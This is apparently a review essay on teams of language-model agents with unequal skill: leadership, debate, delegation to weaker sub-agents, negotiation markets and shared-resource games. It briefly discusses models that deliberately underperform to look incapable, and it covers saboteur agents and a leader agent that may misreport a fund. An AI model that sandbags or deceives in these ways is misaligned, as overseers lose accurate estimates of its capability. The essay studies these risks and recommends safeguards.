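Partners also change, most abruptly when an owner replaces the underlying model. Feng and colleagues simulated such shifts by altering which peer was reliable in part of the record. When 90% of the record reflected the new situation, the memory helped all five models that used it. When the record was split evenly between the old and new situations, the memory made four of the five less accurate than they were without it. With the memory, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 71% to 77% in the first case and fell from 69% to 66% in the second.

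Chu and Huang include a scenario that shows how much an update should count. A partner does three jobs, the first and last of type X and the second of type Y. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type, independently of the other. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time otherwise. After the first job, a software update affects only X. The update has a 40% chance of replacing the partner's ability at X with a new one that is equally likely to be good or bad.

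If the first job succeeds, the probability that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The update then lowers it to 0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 72.5%. A failure on the last job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the 3.50 for guaranteed completion. Without the update, the expected cost would have been 2.10, so the update cuts the advantage of delegating from 1.40 to 0.32. If the first job fails, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should pay for the guarantee.

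The result of the Y job should not affect the last decision, because the two abilities are independent. An agent that keeps one overall score would wrongly become more cautious about X after a failure at Y.

In practice, nobody tells the agent how likely an update is to change its partner. The agent can give older results less weight, as Feng and colleagues do with *γ*. A value close to 1 averages over more results and gives a steadier estimate, while a lower value reacts faster when the partner changes. If partners announced which model version they run, the agent could sharply discount their earlier results at each update and keep *γ* close to 1 the rest of the time.

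An incompetent agent may also have a record that shows no errors. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that carry out every step of a plan correctly although the plan could never have worked. For example, an agent might keep searching the web and get valid results each time without ever finding evidence that bears on the question. A partner that counts error messages would rate this agent highly, so the record should count goals achieved instead.

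Wang and colleagues try to catch plans that can't work before anyone carries them out. Agents with different roles and information score each candidate plan and predict how the others would score it, and the system favours plans whose scores stay stable. Combined with a memory of past misjudgements, this method raised success rates by an average of 9.75% across six benchmarks. However, stable scores are only indirect evidence that a plan can work.

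Chu and Huang point out that a partner that succeeded with help may fail without it. Success on easy jobs is also little evidence that a partner can do hard ones. Before relying on a partner's record, an agent should therefore ask whether the partner earned it under the conditions that now apply.

A poor record can also mislead, since some models can deliberately underperform. An owner who gives an agent broad access because it seems too weak to do much with it is relying on an estimate that the agent may be able to control. Limits on an agent's access should depend on the damage the access would allow, however incompetent the agent appears.

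## Leading, following and delegating in teams of unequal skill

Once an agent has a rough estimate of its partners' competence, the team still has to decide who leads, whose answer to follow when members disagree, and which jobs to delegate. Experiments with language models only partly support giving the strongest member the most authority, even when all the agents have the same goal.

### Who leads

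Davidson and colleagues studied leadership with mazes that two agents solve by talking. Each maze is a 6×6 grid with a shortest route of about seven to nine steps. Each agent gets a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. Both agents must agree on a move before it counts. They can describe the maze however they like, and a third model reads the conversation and works out which route they agreed on.

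The score measures progress rather than success rate. It is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short in an eight-step maze scores 0.75.

The researchers first tested 32 models alone to separate skill at mazes from skill at teamwork. About half solved the mazes almost perfectly with a full map. When a single model received two half-maps instead, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When each half went to a separate copy of the same model, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone. Performance fell most for small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them). Size alone didn't determine how well a model did, since grok-3-mini, which was reportedly not distilled, did better than grok-3.

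When the partners were unequal, the result also depended on who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In both cases o3 could refuse any bad move, but this veto did not fully make up for letting the weaker model lead.

The opening messages suggest why. When o3 opened, it set out a complete coordinate system, fixed the starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed the next steps. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, it explained the map symbols but didn't say how to refer to a cell or make clear where the route began. In its replies, o3 partly imitated this style. It still suggested coordinates, but it planned only a step or two ahead and no longer tried to agree on the whole map. GPT-4.1 mini, in turn, adopted conventions that o3 had introduced.

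Davidson and colleagues then tested how much of o3's help a weak pair needed. In their method, relay inference, a strong model takes part in the first few messages and a weaker one then replaces it. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two weak models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half of the map at that point, so it couldn't simply have given away the route. In the opposite arrangement, two weak copies started and o3 later replaced one of them. The longer the weak copies had talked, the less o3 could repair. A developer who can afford only a little of an expensive model's time should therefore use it at the beginning.

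Speaking first also gives an agent more influence in debates, where agents answer a question, read each other's arguments and revise. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) put one strong model in a debate with two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. The experiment used ten pairings of models and about 800 multiple-choice questions. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer in 80% of cases if that model spoke first and in 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. Order therefore affected the strong model's influence much more than the group's accuracy.

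A good leader also can't make up for weak workers. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests teams whose members have to find and handle objects, a stronger leader helped a mixed team cover more of the task, but the team still fell well short of one with only strong models.

The stronger member does not have to lead at every step. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), an agent and a person steer two figures through a maze, and the agent decides each turn whether to move its own figure or let the person move. They succeed when either can use the shorter route, so a less capable partner may still be the right one to move. The models that solved mazes reliably alone kept the move almost every time when the person had no advantage, and gave it to the person in roughly 80% of first decisions when the person's route was shorter. Command R, the weakest model when working alone, did not adjust its choice this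 way. With only four models, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to let the weakest member choose the leader.

As a working rule, the stronger agent should open and use its first message to establish how the team will refer to things, where the team stands, what information is missing and what happens next. If a weaker partner has already opened with something vague, the stronger agent should restate these points in full instead of continuing in the same style. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but it follows from what went wrong with o3.

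### Finding the expert and using the expert

Leading a discussion doesn't settle whose answer the team should adopt. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, distinguish two ways a team can waste an expert's knowledge. The team may not find out who the expert is, or it may know and still not use that knowledge.

One study adapted exercises from research on human teams. In one, Lost at Sea, four agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire. One agent receives the official expert reasoning about every item. The team discusses the ranking for four rounds, and its error is the sum of the differences between its ranks and the official ones. Comparing a team that doesn't know who the expert is with one that does shows the loss from failing to identify the expert. Comparing the informed team with the expert working alone shows the loss from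 failing to use the expert.

Telling teams of AI agents which member was the expert barely helped them. In Lost at Sea, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's without this information and 59% larger with it. In a similar exercise about a crash on the moon, the figures were 79% and 82%. Naming the expert helped more in a third task, about choosing a student president, where it reduced the excess error from 99% to 74%. Human teams usually reach the expert's level once they know who it is.

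In one conversation, the expert explained why a heating unit belonged low on the list, and another agent proposed moving it up to about eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three tasks, teams did significantly worse the more their members proposed such compromises, and better the more the non-experts deferred to the expert. These are correlations, and the agents were small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini). Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages these compromises, but they didn't test this.

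Compromise does more harm in a larger team because the expert's answer has less weight in the average. Suppose an item belongs in 12th place, and the expert says 12th while the three other members say 4th. The average is 6th, which is six places off. With seven other members saying 4th, the average is 5th, which is seven places off. Pappu and colleagues found the same trend in teams of two, four and eight, with larger teams falling further short of their expert.

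The same arithmetic protects a team against a saboteur. If the item belongs in 4th place and the member who says 12th is lying, the average is only two places off in a team of four and one place off in a team of eight. When the researchers told one agent to argue for the worst possible ranking, the results were hardly any worse. Averaging dilutes an expert's answer just as it dilutes a saboteur's, because each is alone in giving an answer far from the rest. However, the sabotage tests had no expert in the team, so they don't show how one team would handle both at once.

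The paper's headline losses, from 6.3% to 41.1%, come from a different set of tests, in which teams of varied models answered benchmark questions. The percentages compare the team with whichever member did best on each question. The table of correct answers shows that this is a much higher standard than the overall score of the best single model.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Right member chosen every time |
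|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The 41.1% loss is the relative drop from 47.5% to 28.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. The same team scored one percentage point below the best single model. MATH-500 was the only benchmark on which a team without a named expert fell far behind its best member.

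Naming the expert helped much more here than in the ranking exercises. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500 it closed more than half of the gap to the last column, and on four of the five benchmarks the team then beat its best single model. However, the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, based on which models had done best on it, and a real team would not have that information. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions. The results still weaken the paper's general conclusion that using the expert is the main difficulty and finding the expert a minor one. A likely reason for the difference is that it is easy to compromise on a ranking, while two answers to a factual question have no middle ground.

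### How weaker peers spoil correct answers

Discussion can pull a strong model towards a wrong answer even when there is no middle ground between the answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three models answer independently, then read each other's reasoning and revise twice. The models, from strongest to weakest, were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy of the majority answer before and after discussion.

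| Group | Common-sense questions | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

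Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the seven-point drop on MMLU with two Mistral models probably isn't. Across the experiments, agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent in the group agreed with it.

Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by promising the agents a reward for correct answers and telling them to maximise it. The harmful changes didn't become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. Telling agents to care about the truth therefore isn't enough when they can't tell whose argument is better.

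Debate worked far better on logic puzzles in which each character is a truth-teller, a liar or a spy, who may lie or tell the truth. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, had teams discuss the characters one at a time. With four characters, the share of puzzles solved rose from 17% to 69%, and with eight it rose from 3% to 36%. A stronger model broke ties, which may have inflated these figures, but the individual agents' answers also improved greatly.

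Strong members that started in a wrong majority switched to the right answer far more often than weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in under 4% of cases in one of its teams. Wu and colleagues found that these corrections, although fairly rare, contributed most to the final accuracy. Teams did not exceed the limit set by their strongest reasoner.

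The type of question may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. In a logic puzzle, an agent can check an argument against the characters' statements. A claim about common sense or general knowledge is harder to check, so the agent has to judge it by how convincing it sounds or how many others agree. In the tests by Wynn and colleagues, discussion helped several groups with school maths but none with common-sense questions. Research on human groups has long made a similar point, that a correct member must be able to demonstrate the answer to the others.

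### When a mixed debate is worth having

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, offer a rough formula for what a group gains from one different member. They replaced one of three copies of a model with another model and measured how the accuracy of the remaining copies, the receivers, changed after they first saw each other's answers. They subtracted whatever improvement three copies achieved among themselves. The gain was approximately

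gain ≈ *κ* × max(*A*<sub>peer</sub> − *A*<sub>receiver</sub>, 0) × *ρ*

*A* is a model's accuracy before any discussion, and *ρ* is its uptake, the probability that a receiver with a wrong answer ends up right when the newcomer was right. The constant *κ* was about 1.09. The newcomer has to be more accurate than the receivers, and the receivers have to adopt its correct answers.

A test of this used Qwen 7B, which answered 58.7% of a set of hard maths problems correctly. A newcomer with 67.8% accuracy raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.9 points, and one with 80.2% raised it by 16.9 points. Qwen's uptake was about the same, at 62% and 60%. Using the uptake measured with the first newcomer, the fitted model predicted a gain of 15.1 points from the second.

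Part of the fit is automatic, because if the stronger model knows nearly everything the weaker one knows, the difference in their accuracy nearly equals the share of questions on which the stronger one can help the weaker one. The formula is still useful for deciding whether a debate is promising, provided someone has measured both quantities on similar questions.

Willingness to listen helps little if the newcomer is less accurate. On questions that required combining several facts, Nilayam and colleagues added a model that was 10.8 points less accurate than the receivers. When the receivers were wrong and the newcomer was right, the receivers ended up right 62.5% of the time. But they also gave up more correct answers, and their accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

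Even a helpful debate may be a poor use of resources if the team could ask its strongest member instead. In nine pairings where the newcomer was stronger, five rounds of debate used a median of 62 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as one answer from the newcomer alone. The group's best round beat that answer in only three of the nine pairings.

Xu and colleagues got a more favourable result. Their strong models averaged 62.3% alone and their weak models 41.3%, and the mixed groups did better than the strong models alone in either speaking order. But a twelve-message debate takes much more computation than a single answer, so a fairer comparison would let the strong model make several attempts.

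Mixed groups can also be harder to corrupt. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), when agents in a group of three Llama 3.1 70B models changed their answers to hard maths problems, 89% of the new answers were wrong. The share fell to 35% when GPT-OSS 120B replaced one of the Llama models, but rose to 90% when the researchers told GPT-OSS to defend a wrong answer.

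In a further test, a team had one Llama saboteur and two honest Llamas. When both honest members first answered a problem correctly, at least one of them finished with a wrong answer 31% of the time. Replacing one honest Llama with an honest GPT-OSS cut this to 6%. GPT-OSS is much better than Llama at these problems, and its own answers counted towards the 6%, so the improvement may be due more to its skill than to its being a different model.

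### How far to defer

The ranking exercises suggest that members should defer more, because agents without the relevant information refused to follow the one that had it. The groups with Mistral had the opposite problem. They lost correct answers because agents that were right deferred too readily to others that were wrong.

The harder conflict concerns a strong agent that is usually right. Xu and colleagues told the strong model, when it spoke last, to be less agreeable. Its influence rose from 59% to 68%, and the group's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. When they also told the weak models to be more agreeable, the strong model's influence rose to 71%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%. The drop is less than one point, so it is only weak evidence that weaker members sometimes have something to add, which the team loses if they defer too much.

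Open disagreement can also help in a pair. In the mazes, Grok-3-mini did nearly as well with other models as with a copy of itself. When a partner wrongly rejected one of its moves, it worked out where their maps differed, corrected their shared understanding of the maze and asked for agreement again.

When agents disagree, a reasonable rule is to check any argument that can be checked, whoever made it. If the argument can't be checked, the agent should follow the partner that has information the others lack or a clearly better record on this kind of question, rather than settle for an answer halfway between. Working out an answer before reading a trusted peer's also lets the strong agent open the discussion without erasing what weaker members know. This combination is an inference, and no experiment here tested it as a whole.

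The rule has a limit because a trusted expert can turn out to be hostile, like the saboteur, or badly mistaken. Before the team takes a step it can't undo, even a trusted expert should have to show a source or a check that others can repeat.

### Handing work to a weaker agent

A strong agent often skips discussion and gives part of the job to a cheaper agent, then uses the result. Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* with Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding tools that can start sub-agents. The agents answered questions from a collection of files in which one or more false records contradicted the true one. The strong model either read the files itself or had a sub-agent read them and received only a report.

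The table shows how many of 180 questions ended with the false answer.

| Strong and weaker model | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model delegating to weaker | Strong model delegating to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, test A | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, test B | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

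The team's error rate followed the weaker reader's much more closely than the strong model's. The paper's title overstates this a little, since in test A the team made about half as many errors as the weaker model alone. A strong model isn't always a safe reader either. Some other false records fooled the strong models almost every time when they worked alone, and delegating made little difference.

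In a control where the files contained no false record, delegation to the weaker model produced no errors of this kind in 180 questions with either tool, so the handover alone didn't cause the errors. In a second control, the sub-agent was as strong as the delegating agent, and errors stayed at or near zero. One difference remained in the commercial tools, because the strong model wrote its own instructions to the sub-agent. The researchers could hold these instructions constant only in their own test program.

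The strong model also became less careful when it received a report. When it read the files itself in test A, it pointed out a warning sign in the false record every time. The weaker model's reports mentioned the sign in only 96 of 180 cases, and the strong model still accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96.

Wang and Mannby suggest that a model that delegates is still able to verify but loses the occasion to do so. A model that searches the files itself comes across the true record and can check against it, while a model that reads a finished report has no particular reason to look further. In test A, Opus 5 averaged 6.3 tool steps when it worked alone and 3.2 when it delegated. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because delegation also changed what the model was looking at. Wang and Mannby say that a proper test, which they haven't run, would keep the delegation and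 either require or forbid one look at the original record.

Simple precautions helped. In a smaller test, the false answer prevailed in 15 of 40 cases without precautions. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between those two results is too small to show which precaution works better. When the strong model was told to read the record itself, there were no errors in 40 cases.

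Such a check has to go back to the original source, because adding another strong model at the end of the chain doesn't protect against earlier errors. In a simulation, five models wrote final answers based on a worker's report. When the worker had been fooled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When they had the original source, they made no errors in 780 cases.

Delegation can still be worthwhile if false records are rare enough. Suppose a strong model's reading costs 10 units, a weaker model's costs 1, and a wrong answer costs 1,000. Delegation then saves 9 units per question. At the rates in test A, it adds 74 errors per 180 questions that involve a false record, an expected loss of 411 units for each such question. Delegation is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about 2% of questions involve a false record.

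### Handing work to an equal

Delegating to an equally strong sub-agent avoided the false records, but it can still lower accuracy. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model that searched the web itself with a pair of identical models, one of which handed each search to the other. The questions covered book publication years, the ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and product launches. Both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before the models' training ended, but on newer facts the single model averaged 75% and the pair 66%.

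The pair did worse partly because the delegating model added wrong assumptions to the request. Asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent correctly answered 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question. When GPT-5 delegated a question about a new book and specified the type of work, it gave the right type only 4% to 6% of the time. A model working alone makes such mistakes too, but it can compare its assumption with the search results.

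The pair also did worse than the single model when a website refused access, answering 54% of the affected questions correctly compared with 73%. The sub-agent had encountered the block, but its final report often didn't mention it, so the delegating model would send the sub-agent to the same site again. Telling sub-agents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

On new growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89% when it worked alone to 35% when it had to delegate, while Qwen3 30B did better with delegation in six of eight tests. Letting the models choose whether to delegate didn't help on average. They answered 21% of the items from memory, and accuracy on new facts was 64%.

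Whether to delegate a job depends as much on the kind of job as on the skill of the agent that receives it. Work is easiest to hand over when the result is easy to check without repeating the work, as with a program that has good tests. Wang and Mannby saw no harm from delegation in a code repository, where the agent could confirm a claim with one search. Reading that decides the answer is a poor candidate for delegation, because a summary leaves out what a careful reader would have noticed. If the strong agent delegates it anyway, it should pass on the user's question word for word and mark its own guesses as guesses. It should also ask for the passage that supports the answer and a list of the sources the sub-agent could not open.

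## When a stronger and a weaker agent want different things

Delegation is simplest between agents that want the same result. A buyer and a seller want different results, as do a driver and a pedestrian who both want the same stretch of road. When such agents also differ in ability, the stronger one may exploit the weaker one. The weaker one can also exploit the stronger one, because others are tempted to take advantage of an agent known to be careful.

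### The crossing game

Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car, and that crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting 0 and being hit −100. If the car fails to yield with probability *q*, crossing is worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q* on average. This beats waiting only if *q* is below 1/101, or about 1%. The pedestrian therefore has good reason to wait when the driver might be drunk or distracted. But if the pedestrian knows the car will always yield, the pedestrian always crosses and the car always has to wait.

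The numbers are invented, but the argument comes from Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), which treats the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A good way to win is to seem willing to die rather than swerve, and a law-abiding automated car can't do that. Millard-Ball's earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), adds that cyclists could exploit the same caution, and that automated cars might cut in front of each other because each could count on the other to brake.

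The argument holds only if the car has enough distance to stop and, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out, people can tell which cars are automated. Suppose they can't, and human drivers fail to yield 4% of the time. Pedestrians then face an average risk above 1% until automated cars make up just over three-quarters of the traffic. Until then, the risk from careless human drivers also protects automated cars that look like human-driven ones, but a distinctive row of roof sensors removes this protection.

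The game describes what a calculating pedestrian would do, but it doesn't measure how often real people do it. Many wait out of habit or courtesy, and some step out without noticing the car.

### Should a cautious car become more assertive?

An operator could try to restore the pedestrian's doubt by making its cars yield less often. In the game, this works only if the car fails to yield to more than 1% of the people who step out, which no operator could defend. The threat also wouldn't deter people who don't weigh the risk, such as small children, so the victims would include people who never meant to exploit the car.

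A car can be assertive in a milder way before anyone is in the road. If it has right of way, it can move off promptly and keep going past someone standing on the kerb, provided it could still stop if that person stepped out. This avoids needless yielding, which delays everyone behind the car and teaches people to expect cars to yield. But a car that commits earlier has less time to correct a wrong guess about what somebody is about to do.

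It is hard to tell from accident reports how a self-driving car's software should change. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists, despite the cars' low rate of injury crashes. Either a bold car or a bold pedestrian can cause a close call, and the two causes require opposite changes to the software.

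Something other than the car can deter pedestrians. In the game, a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than 1 works as well as a 1% chance of being hit. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking as options for planners. If the police caught one offender in twenty, the fine would have to be worth more than 20 on the same scale. Planners could also accept that automated cars will be slow in dense districts and give those streets to pedestrians. So the outcome is partly a question of who should have the road, which a car's designer has no special authority to answer.

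### Project Deal

In a market, the stronger agent has more opportunity to use its advantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person received a budget of $100 and an agent with instructions based on the interview. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on a chat channel without consulting their owners.

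The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know about this difference, or that only one of the all-Opus markets would count. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

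Users were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so the comparison is less confounded than most. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. In one example, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

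The owners didn't notice, rating Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Not knowing the alternatives can't fully explain this, since participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. If people had no preference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

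Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't make up for a weak model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap, or check prices more carefully, which could narrow it. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the stronger one earns more for its user. The random assignment still makes the result credible, but only for two models from one family.

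### Where the stronger model wins and where it doesn't

Liang and Xu (2026) tested more model families in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their test, a seller that makes goods for 30 each negotiates with a shop that resells them for 60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low. With high demand, the best contract creates a joint profit of about 2,160, so ten percentage points of it are worth about 216.

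Within one family, the stronger model did better in both roles. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 as buyer | GPT-5-mini as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

This agrees with Project Deal, but the pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were all their makers' top models and found almost equally efficient contracts when each played against itself. But as a seller against the other two, Gemini kept 47.9% of the profit and Qwen only 27.3%, so making the total profit large is evidently a different skill from getting a large share of it. Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the profit, while Qwen as a seller tended to respond passively with its costs plus a margin.

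Larger models also did not always bargain better in tests by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*). They scored buyers on money saved, movement from the seller's opening price and how well the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. With several products on offer, GPT-4o mini scored 1.49 and the larger GPT-4o scored 1.05. The open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b were level with a single product, but the larger one did better with several.

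A better negotiating method partly compensated for a smaller model. Oh and colleagues prompted buyers to estimate the seller's cost and calculate their gain at each possible price. Unlike an instruction to "negotiate hard", this prompt tells the agent what to calculate. With several products, it raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 0.99 to 1.41, above the 1.27 that gpt-oss-120b achieved without it.

An owner's instructions can affect a deal more than the choice of model does, if they change what the agent counts as a good deal and not just its tone. Liang and Xu gave each agent a figure for its patience, meaning how much of its profit would remain after each further round, and told both sides both figures. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was the impatient side to about 67% when the seller was, a difference of about 41 points. The range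 between strong and weak models was only about 17 points.

An older comparison, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found clearer effects of size. It had agents bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Among six Qwen2.5 models, larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The study also paired three weak models with the strong DeepSeek-R1. Compared with the prices DeepSeek-R1 reached against itself, weak sellers received 7% to 14% less and weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more. Because the goods cost the seller the same either way, the sellers' profit fell by a larger percentage than the price. For buyers, even 1% came to more than $15,000 on average, because the sample included houses.

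### How a weaker agent gives its owner's money away

Some of these losses come from being outbargained, and some from plain mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions forbade it. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the top tier never did. Most of the failures came from two older models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B.

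Buyers in the consumer experiment made a mistake similar to the cautious car's. Sellers asked early what the buyer's budget was, and many buyers told them, although their instructions said not to reveal it unless necessary. The sellers then quoted prices near that figure, even when it was above the list price, and some buyers paid. Cooperativeness does no harm with a partner who shares the agent's goal, but here it helped the seller charge more.

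Buyers with a large budget bargained less well, even when they kept it secret. They tended to accept any price within the budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. An owner could therefore give the agent a limit below the true one and raise it only if the talks fail. The limit shouldn't be absurdly low, because some weak buyers with such limits argued until the 30 rounds ran out.

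The true limit should also be enforced outside the model. A few lines of ordinary code can block any payment above the budget or any sale below cost, however persuasive the other agent was. This prevents the worst deals, but it still allows poor ones that stay within the limit, such as a Haiku seller accepting $38 for a bike worth $65.

### Power over a shared resource

An agent can also be stronger because of its position. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, put four copies of one model in charge of a common fund of $120. In each of 12 rounds, every agent decided how much to take. Whatever remained then doubled, up to $120, but if less than $12 remained, the fund was gone. An agent's payoff in each round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left behind.

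These payoffs give each agent an incentive to take too much. Taking another $3 earns the taker $1 but lowers every agent's share of the remainder by $0.75. The taker gains a net $0.25, while the group loses $2.

Borah compared a group of equals with three groups in which one agent had more power. The table counts the runs in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds, for six models with five runs each.

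| Power of the leading agent | Runs that lasted (of 30) |
|---|---|
| None, all agents equal | 27 |
| "Boss": sees what the others took, then takes up to $30 like them | 14 |
| "King": sees what the others took, then takes any amount | 7 |
| "King" who also tells the others how large the fund is, truthfully or not | 4 |

A king that empties the fund exploits the others, but it also harms itself. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns 25 once. If it takes only $15, it earns 20, the fund refills, and it can earn the same in every round, for a total of 240. The king therefore benefits from restraint, at least until the last round. In two successful runs, one with GPT-4o and one with o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share only at the end.

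General ability didn't guarantee such restraint. GPT-4o kept the fund going in all five of its runs with a truthful king. The newer GPT-5 did so in none, although it succeeded every time with a boss. The boss and the king both move last and differ mainly in the $30 limit, and keeping that limit doubled the number of runs that lasted. An owner who must let one agent act last should therefore cap what it can take and let the others see the true state of the resource.

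All four agents used the same model, so the experiment isolates the effect of power from that of skill. A leader more skilled than the rest might manage the fund better or take from it more cleverly.

### Selfish and selfless cars

Self-interest did much less harm in a traffic simulation described in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025). Automated cars on a three-lane ring road learned when to change lanes. Each car was rewarded for its own speed and penalised slightly for each lane change, but got no reward for the speed of others. The researchers looked for what they call collective rationality, in which self-interested groups reach an arrangement that leaves neither worse off than before.

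Such an arrangement is possible because automated cars can follow each other closely. The simulation assumes that an automated car stays 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, while human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind any car. Automated cars therefore need less road when they travel as a group. If, for example, human drivers need 55% of the road's width to maintain their old speed and the automated cars need 35%, the remaining 10% is a surplus the two groups can share.

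Chen and colleagues estimated that human drivers received about 65% of this surplus, even though only the automated cars had learned to be selfish. The claim that both groups benefit is a little generous. Across the 12 combinations of traffic density and share of automated cars, human drivers lost at most 1% of their speed compared with ordinary lane changing, and automated cars at most 4%. Chen and colleagues considered these losses acceptable. The result also depends on the assumed gaps, and all the automated cars shared one trained network, so the study did not test selfish cars from rival firms.

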